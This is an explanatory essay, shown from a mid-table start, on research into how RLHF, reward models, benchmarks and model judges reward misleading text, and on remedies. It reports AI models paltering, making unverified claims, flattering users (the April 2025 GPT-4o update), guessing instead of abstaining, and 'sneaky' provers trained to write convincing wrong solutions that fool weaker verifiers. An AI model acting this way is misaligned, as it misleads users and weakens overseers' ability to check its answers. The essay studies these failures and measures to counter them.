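| Honest | True | True | False | False | 0.01 |
| Liar | False | False | True | True | 0.01 |
| Optimist | True | True | True | False | 0.35 |
| Indifferent | True | False | False | True | 1.00 |

"Machine Bullshit" measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. Its index is 1 minus the absolute value of r, the correlation between beliefs and claims. A model that consistently lies therefore scores the same as an honest one, which fits Frankfurt's view that the liar, unlike the bullshitter, pays attention to the truth. r is negative for the liar and positive for the honest model. In the paper's experiment, the index rose from 0.379 before RLHF to 0.665 after it.

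The optimist's index is well above zero, even though the optimist only has a lower threshold for saying yes. It affirms the three statements it finds most likely and denies the fourth, so its claims still follow the order of its beliefs. RLHF made the real models say yes far more often, so part of the rise in their index could reflect a lower threshold instead of indifference to truth. The index can't be calculated for a model that affirms everything, because the correlation is undefined.

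The way *Machine Bullshit* measures belief is also open to doubt. The researchers put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first token of its reply as its belief. That probability is another output of the model, so the training that changed the model's claims may have changed this probability too. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, similar probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but a signal can carry information about truth without being a belief. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, whom the paper cites, hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. The researchers reply that they mean only the model's "effective belief", the way it represents reality internally. The shop results don't depend on this dispute, because they compare the assistant's claims with a table it was given.

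### Four forms of bullshit

The paper also sorts misleading text into four forms. Another language model, o3-mini, labelled responses from the shop and from BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants recommend products or give advice.

| Form | What it is | Reported rise in the shop | Reported rise in BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording that adds no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% |
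| Paltering | True statements, selected to mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% |

People find these forms hard to recognise. In two studies with 1,500 participants in total, agreement between participants ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels matched the majority verdict 70–90% of the time, but with so little agreement, a different group might have produced a different majority.

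The researchers also estimated how much worse a customer's purchase turned out when a response contained each form. After RLHF, paltering did the most harm, at 0.89 on their scale, up from 0.49. Unverified claims scored 0.53, while empty rhetoric and weasel words did no measurable harm. RLHF increased every kind of bad text in this shop, but the harm came from specific claims that customers couldn't check.

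### What raters and reward models prefer

Most of the early evidence on raters concerns confidence and length. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that assertive wording distorted raters' judgements of how many factual errors a text contained, and offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. That year, Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported that most of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined preference data used for training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

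These studies used models and data that are now several years old. Correlations in preference data are also hard to interpret, because longer answers often contain more information and an uncertain answer may come from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, to separate it from whatever usually accompanies it. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate its length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions had the marks of a rewrite. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority view. Four open reward models scored the same pairs.

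On average across the five features, humans tended slightly to prefer responses with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to prefer responses with more of it (0.36). Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists.

The training data for those reward models contained much milder preferences. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used it, and the answer in list form 65.5% of the time when only one was a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn a slight tendency in the data into a strong one. If so, the second premise of the approval argument is too optimistic about reward models, because they add their own mistakes to the raters'.

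Developers can train against a particular bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra examples in which a normal answer beat an exaggerated one. The models' disagreement with people then fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery.

Such corrections may have side effects on the chat model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model of 3 billion parameters with a more recent reward model and subtracted points from the reward for every hundred tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open trivia questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The researchers argue that the penalty pushed training towards another feature that the reward model scored highly. They examined 30 published methods for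 removing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

Part of this result could have a simpler explanation. A model that has to be brief may drop its hedges and intermediate reasoning first, which would make it sound surer and get more answers wrong even if the reward model didn't favor confidence. Without the penalty, the same training with the same reward model left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. This evidence comes from only one small model, but it counts against the idea that RLHF always makes a model overconfident.

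### Does approval favour vague text?

Training on human approval may plausibly reward vague text, because an empty text such as Answer B about honey gives raters no error to mark down. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why reward models score vague text highly. They did not test it, and the people in their study did not show the same preference.

Their vague answers also differ from Answer B. In one example, the claim that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" becomes a claim that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague version has no hedges and covers more topics. The researchers define this bias as a preference for many non-specific claims over a few specific ones. A reward model that scored the vague version higher might be responding to its breadth, just as it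 might respond to length.

A rater who compares two answers side by side can reject the vague one for not answering the question. Vagueness makes an answer less likely to be wrong, but it may still lose more approval than it saves unless raters find many errors in specific answers. If they rarely check, a specific wrong answer loses little approval and still looks more helpful. The evidence fits this account better, since the rater preferences researchers have found are mostly for length and assertiveness, and paltering and unverified claims rose most in the simulated shop. Training on approval therefore seems more likely to produce text like Answer C than Answer B.

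If raters dislike uncertainty, why do models habitually hedge? Part of the answer is that they don't hedge everywhere. Liu and colleagues found that models often stated short factual answers flatly even when their repeated answers disagreed. Hedging is much more common on contentious subjects. On questions of political opinion, *Machine Bullshit* found weasel words in 36% to 83% of responses, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest and GPT-4o-mini the highest.

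This pattern could have several causes. People hedge when they write about medicine, law and politics, and a model learns to imitate such writing before any rater sees its output. Developers may also put cautious wording into the example answers they use for fine-tuning, or set rules for sensitive subjects. Approval could also contribute, since a firm political opinion would annoy many more raters than a vague one. RLHF did raise the frequency of weasel words by about 9.8% on the political questions, but none of these studies separates the causes. A developer could do so by asking the model the same questions after each stage of training and counting the hedges separately for facts, advice and politics. The stage at which hedging jumped would suggest the cause, such as the example answers if it came after fine-tuning on them, or approval if it came after RLHF.

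### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A clear case of this problem in a commercial product was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update produced responses geared to pleasing users, which flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

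OpenAI traced the sycophancy partly to a change in the reward. According to the company's statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In effect, the company had given more weight to a source of approval that was worse at detecting sycophancy.

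This evidence comes from a real product and lacks the artificial gaps of the experiment on reading passages, but it has other limits. The account comes from OpenAI, which combined several changes in the update and did not publish a test of each one alone. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in passing also differ from paid raters with instructions, a distinction that Chandna and colleagues stress. Flattery is also a different fault from a convincing wrong explanation. A user can often notice flattery without outside knowledge, which may be why complaints came within days, but noticing a false figure for water activity requires that knowledge.

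*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the problem before release. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because trials in which users compared it with the old version gave positive results. Such a trial measures whether users like the new version, so it can miss the same faults as a reward based on their ratings.

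In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people tire of, and with bad advice whose results they later see. It would help less with explanations that readers never check, because someone who never learns that an answer was wrong has no reason to become dissatisfied with it.

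## How tests and automated judges reward looking correct

Developers also use tests to choose between versions of a model. Most test scores come from an answer key or from another language model acting as judge. Polished writing doesn't affect a score based on an answer key, but this kind of test can still reward a model for bluffing.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know", and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right.

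Next-word training can teach a model spelling, which follows patterns, but it leaves the model to guess at many facts that don't, such as birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from this training will have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should make up at least 20% of them, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but that would lower its test scores. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

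OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini wins. Subtracting points for errors reverses the order:

| Points lost per error | o4-mini, per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions |
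|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of one point, both models would score below zero, so a model that refused every question would beat them.

### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

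p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

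In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea on four models with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They added a simple check against errors, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores with and without this check.

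| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | 1-point penalty, rule unstated | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% of questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

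The middle column shows that the penalty alone makes the check worthwhile, whether or not the model knows the rule. Stating the rule also raised every model's score without the check, most of all Grok 4's. All four models were still overconfident, though, and scored below zero without the check when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points. The researchers also report that the check helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

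### Objections to the incentive argument

Wei Xing objected in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would soon abandon an assistant that said "I don't know" to, say, 30% of their questions. If so, companies would still have a commercial reason to build assistants that guess, even if the tests changed. Stating a confidence threshold partly answers this objection, because users who want a best guess can ask for one. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

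The incentive to score well on tests can't fully explain confident errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so a developer can accept a lower score to get fewer errors. The experiment in *Nature* shows which version a scoring rule would favour, but the researchers did not train any models under the new rule. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

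### What changes with long explanations

The proof covers questions where a grader can mark each answer right, wrong or withheld, but an explanation can mix true, false and vague statements. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that grading by the number of errors would be more natural.

A grader that fails an answer for any false claim would push a model towards giving less detail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with two claims has a 90% chance of containing no falsehood, but one with 25 claims has only a 28% chance.

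To conclude that tests reward confident, detailed explanations, one needs a further premise about how graders treat vague or hedged text. As with human raters, vagueness pays only if graders tolerate it and often catch errors in specific answers. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and catches some share of the wrong ones. A specific answer's chance of passing is:

1 − (chance that it is wrong × chance that the grader catches the error)

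If a specific answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and the grader catches every error, it passes 60% of the time. A vague answer does better if it passes more often than that. If the grader catches only 20% of errors, the specific answer passes 92% of the time, so a vague answer rarely does better.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that model judges favour long answers and pass fluent errors. The grading instructions for WildBench, the only one of the ten tests not marked simply right or wrong, are less clear-cut. They give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know". They give 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems, such as factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information. A response with an invented fact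 can therefore score higher than an honest refusal, but it falls in the same band as one that omits key information. Answer B about honey could fall into either band, depending on whether the judge considers it incomplete or useless.

### How model judges treat hedges

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. Five language models then marked the answers right or wrong. The models were given the correct answers, so they did not need to use the wording as a clue.

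As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges and 73.7% with them. For correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, its acceptance fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. The smallest judge, Llama 3 8B, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges but only 47.8% with them. GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance of correct answers, however, changed by 2 points or less. Confident phrases such as "very confidently" also tended to lower acceptance, though their effect was usually much smaller than that of hedges.

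Hedges also made GPT-4o reject wrong answers more often. Its rejection rate for wrong answers written by GPT-4 rose from 82.1% to 88.6%. GPT-4o was stricter with hedged answers in general, which lowers the score of a model whose answers are mostly right.

Some rejections were reasonable, since one of the added phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take as a refusal to commit. But the hedges hardly affected human judges, who matched the reference verdicts 87.3% of the time without them and 87.0% with them. The human judges marked only 100 answers in each version, but a fall as large as GPT-4o's 19 points would probably have shown up.

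The effect was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and hedges generally affected the larger ones less, so current judges may penalize hedges less. The results support the premise for hedged answers but don't show how judges treat vague ones, because a hedged answer can still give a specific name or date.

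### How model judges treat explanations

Newer evidence comes from judges that read images as well as text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge proposed answers to questions about pictures, including medical scans and charts. The models had no answer key and had to check each answer against the picture. The researchers kept each answer fixed and varied only the explanation that came with it.

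Of 180 answers, 96 were wrong. Averaged over the 14 judges, the results were:

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 |
| Reasoning generated with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 |

Explanations raised these judges' acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, and did not clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because extra approvals of right answers offset most of the extra approvals of wrong ones. A developer who checked only a judge's accuracy would miss the rise in approvals.

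Persuasive rhetoric added nothing to the effect of a plain justification. Cai and colleagues used 41 persuasion techniques and had three language models rate how rhetorical each one sounded. The ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, reduced rejection by 15.2 points, and an information-dense style, rated the least rhetorical, reduced it by 14.4. The average ratings ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a 5-point scale, so the study provides little evidence about extravagant rhetoric. But a filter for manipulative language would miss much of the problem, since ordinary justifications did as much damage.

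Generic explanations, with no details about the picture or the answer, did not have this effect and made judges slightly more likely to reject answers. An explanation taken from a different question raised their rejection rate for correct answers by 30.7 percentage points. Judges were therefore responding to specific support for the answer, whether or not the picture confirmed it. This counts against the idea that model judges reward any text that looks like an explanation. But the answers themselves were always specific, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would treat a vague one.

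The effect varied widely between judges. The eight open models became about 20 points less likely to reject wrong answers, while two of the six commercial ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject them. Many of the judges were also weak at the task, answering only 52% of the questions correctly on average. But weakness doesn't fully explain the effect, because persuasive explanations still lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on 70 easy questions, where the judges' accuracy averaged 93%.

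Judges also gave wrong answers a bigger boost when the answer and explanation formed a single passage, as they do in most chat replies. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the problem themselves first, helped on average. But telling them to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point, so developers would have to test such a fix on each judge.

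### Correcting for length and style

Preference leaderboards rank models by how often people or model judges choose their answers over those of other models. Leaderboard operators can't easily stop either kind of judge from preferring long or heavily formatted answers, but they can estimate how much this preference affects the scores and subtract that effect.

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Yann Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024 that the baseline model's own score ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length, the difficulty of the question and which model wrote the answer. They then used it to calculate what the judge would have chosen had the lengths been equal, which narrowed the range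 to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Models with short answers rose in the ranking, while several open models trained with RLHF fell.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. In August 2024 its researchers adjusted the ranking for the length of answers and the number of headings, lists and bold passages in them. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025.

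These corrections show that form had affected the rankings, but they don't check whether answers are true. A false figure still goes unpenalized if the judge or voter doesn't notice it. The corrected AlpacaEval scores agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's ranking (a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94), but that ranking is also based on preferences. Correcting for length can also take away credit that a longer answer earned by explaining more.

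### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold gives a model a reason to abstain at the right time, but it doesn't reward the model for reporting how sure it is. Proper scoring rules do. They are formulas that give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known is the Brier score:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the probability a model states and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Stating 90% gives 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, and stating 50% gives 0.25. Any stated probability other than 60% makes the expected score worse.

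On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Mehul Damani and colleagues closed this loophole in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by training a model on a combined reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 − Brier score

At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence.

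Replacing the Brier score with another scoring rule can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest one. One common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under that rule, an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason, answer and then state its confidence as a number. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training on right and wrong answers. On mathematics, the error was 0.10, compared with 0.26. Accuracy stayed about the same, and calibration also improved on kinds of questions not used in training.

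This is good evidence that training can make a model's stated confidence more honest without making it less accurate, at least in a small model. But training with this method requires an answer key, as a test does. The method also rewards a single confidence score for the whole answer, so a reader of a long explanation would still not know which claim to doubt.

### Have tests and developers changed their grading?

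Some tests now subtract points for errors. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Only three of the models tested at launch scored above zero.

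The website Live in the Future lists results for three models from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. Its "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was 86%. The rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5 gave about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. It got 57% of all questions right and 0.86 × 43 = 37% wrong. The site mistakenly puts the ratio at about 1.5 by dividing 86 by 57, but the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, its net score would be 57 − 37 = 20 per 100 questions. With a penalty of three points per error, it would be −54. Whether a user is better off with its guesses than with no answer therefore depends on how much harm an error does. Companies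 have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the current leaders.

Some developers now report more than accuracy, but accuracy is often still the headline result. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer below a right answer but above a wrong one, and its report on GPT-5 gives abstentions and errors alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. They also note that developers often use accuracy as the headline result for SimpleQA, contrary to its creators' intentions, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, measures calibration error but uses accuracy as its main score.

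None of these scoring changes addresses empty explanations. A net score requires a grader to mark each answer as right, wrong or withheld, and Answer B doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

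## Explanations built to be checked

Penalising errors can lead a model to guess less often, but it doesn't help a reader check the answers the model still gives. Some researchers have instead tried to change the explanations so that a reader who could not have worked out the answer can still tell whether it is right.

### Training against a weaker checker

Researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to school arithmetic problems (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). The model got better at arithmetic, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and ended up largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

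The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each one is to be right. A line in the prompt tells the prover whether to be helpful or sneaky. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers collect right and wrong solutions and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
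2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns one for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

In each round, the verifier trains on the tricks that fooled it in the last one, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler errors. The helpful prover has to write in a way that sneaky solutions cannot easily imitate. Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every solution from a helpful prover that is always right (completeness) and rejecting every wrong solution that any similar prover could write (soundness), but real models only approximate this.

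Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the prover became weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

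To test whether people benefited too, the researchers had 75 people make almost 16,000 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were right. The game therefore mostly prevented the loss of clarity that ordinary training causes, but did not make solutions clearer than they were at the start.

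The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. According to the paper's summary, people became worse at judging these as training progressed. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. Some errors from late in training were easy to miss. In one solution, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons instead of three.

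The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as RLHF rewards a model for scoring well with a reward model. They continued each round until accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier usually delayed this drop, but people's judgements did not improve significantly in the pilot.

Prover–verifier games are meant for explanations that take a lot of work to check, and they reduce that work. But training requires an answer key, and the researchers tried the games only on easy arithmetic. An empty solution to an arithmetic problem would probably score badly because it has no working to assess. It's much less clear how to train a verifier to reject Answer B about honey, which gives no definite answer to compare with a key.

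### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a solver only to get answers right. A second model, the translator, must then rewrite the solver's work as a proof that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, so that the verifier learns to catch them.

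The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 school arithmetic problems, and the translated proofs were right on 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of dividing the work, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, as they acknowledge. They did not test whether people find the translated proofs easier to check, and report only that the proofs generally became shorter and more structured.

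Preserving accuracy doesn't guarantee that errors will be visible. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to write proofs for those answers too. During training, the translator lost 2 points for a proof of a wrong answer if the verifier rated it less convincing than average, but at most about 1.7 points if the verifier rated it more convincing. The translator therefore scored best with a proof that looked slightly better than average, even when the answer was wrong.

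### Training for the listener

A prover–verifier game assumes that the solution contains steps to check. An answer to a trivia question often has none, so the reader can only judge it by how it sounds. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to sound sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong.

A language model called the speaker answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. Another model, the listener, estimated whether to accept each response. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener had to judge from the wording and details around it. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

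| Speaker's answer | Listener's decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Best |
| Wrong | Reject | Best |
| Right | Reject | Middle |
| Wrong | Accept | Worst |

These rankings served as the preferences in direct preference optimisation. They treat a wrong answer that the listener accepted as the worst outcome, whereas ordinary training on approval would reward it.

Five human annotators accepted or rejected a small Mistral model's answers to 100 trivia questions before and after this training. The researchers left out questions whose answers the annotators already knew. The number of wrong answers the annotators accepted fell from 32 to 17, which lowered the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) from 76% to 41%. Acceptance of right answers barely changed, from 31 answers (84%) to 30 (81%).

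That is a large improvement, though it comes from very few people. Some of it may come from the model declining to answer more often. In a separate automatic test, the model gave no answer to 1% of questions before training and 25% after. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

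Listener-aware training makes a confident tone a better sign of a right answer, which gives readers more reason to judge by form, but it does not make any claim easier to test. One response after training correctly gives the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The confidence is justified, but a reader who didn't know the date would have nothing to check. The training could also produce more nearly empty text, because it ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects for sounding doubtful as high as a right answer that the listener accepts. The model also began to decline questions, even though none of its training examples did so.

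### Explanations or sources?

Developers can also show readers the evidence instead of explaining it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches by having 80 people each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia and written them to be as misleading as possible. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how often participants were right when GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right verdict and when it reached the wrong one.

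| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

Participants did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They avoided most of this harm when they read passages instead, but took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute with an explanation. Overall accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with explanations.

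The choice between explanations and passages depends on how accurate the model is and how much harm an error could do. If the rates in the table held for other models, explanations would make readers more accurate overall than passages would whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, readers would score 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept 65% of the model's errors with explanations, compared with 46% with passages, so passages would remain the safer choice when a single error could do serious harm. The rates may not hold, though, because a better model's remaining errors could be harder to spot.

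Participants who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim. When the explanation was wrong, they got only 43% right, which is not significantly better than with the explanation alone. Showing arguments for and against the claim significantly improved accuracy when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it when that explanation was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for wins. He ranked fifth, but the model made up the third-place ranking in its argument for the claim.

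Software can check some of the evidence before a reader sees it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two models propose quotations for and against a claim, and ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in its source. Another model then judges what the quotations establish, without being told what they were meant to prove. If enough evidence remains, the system issues a verdict with that evidence attached.

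These verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time, and the system gave no verdict on almost half of 300 claims. Code that checks quotations should catch invented ones, which is useful because readers seldom open sources. But a genuine quotation can still fail to support the verdict, so the reader has to judge what it means.

Sources and verified quotations make specific claims easier to check, but they don't make an empty explanation such as Answer B more informative.

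### Making each step easier to see

The layout of an explanation can affect whether readers find its errors, even when the reasoning stays the same. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four formats (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*). Each person judged ten solutions and had to find the faulty step in the wrong ones.

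| Format | Error detection | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | about 60 |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 |

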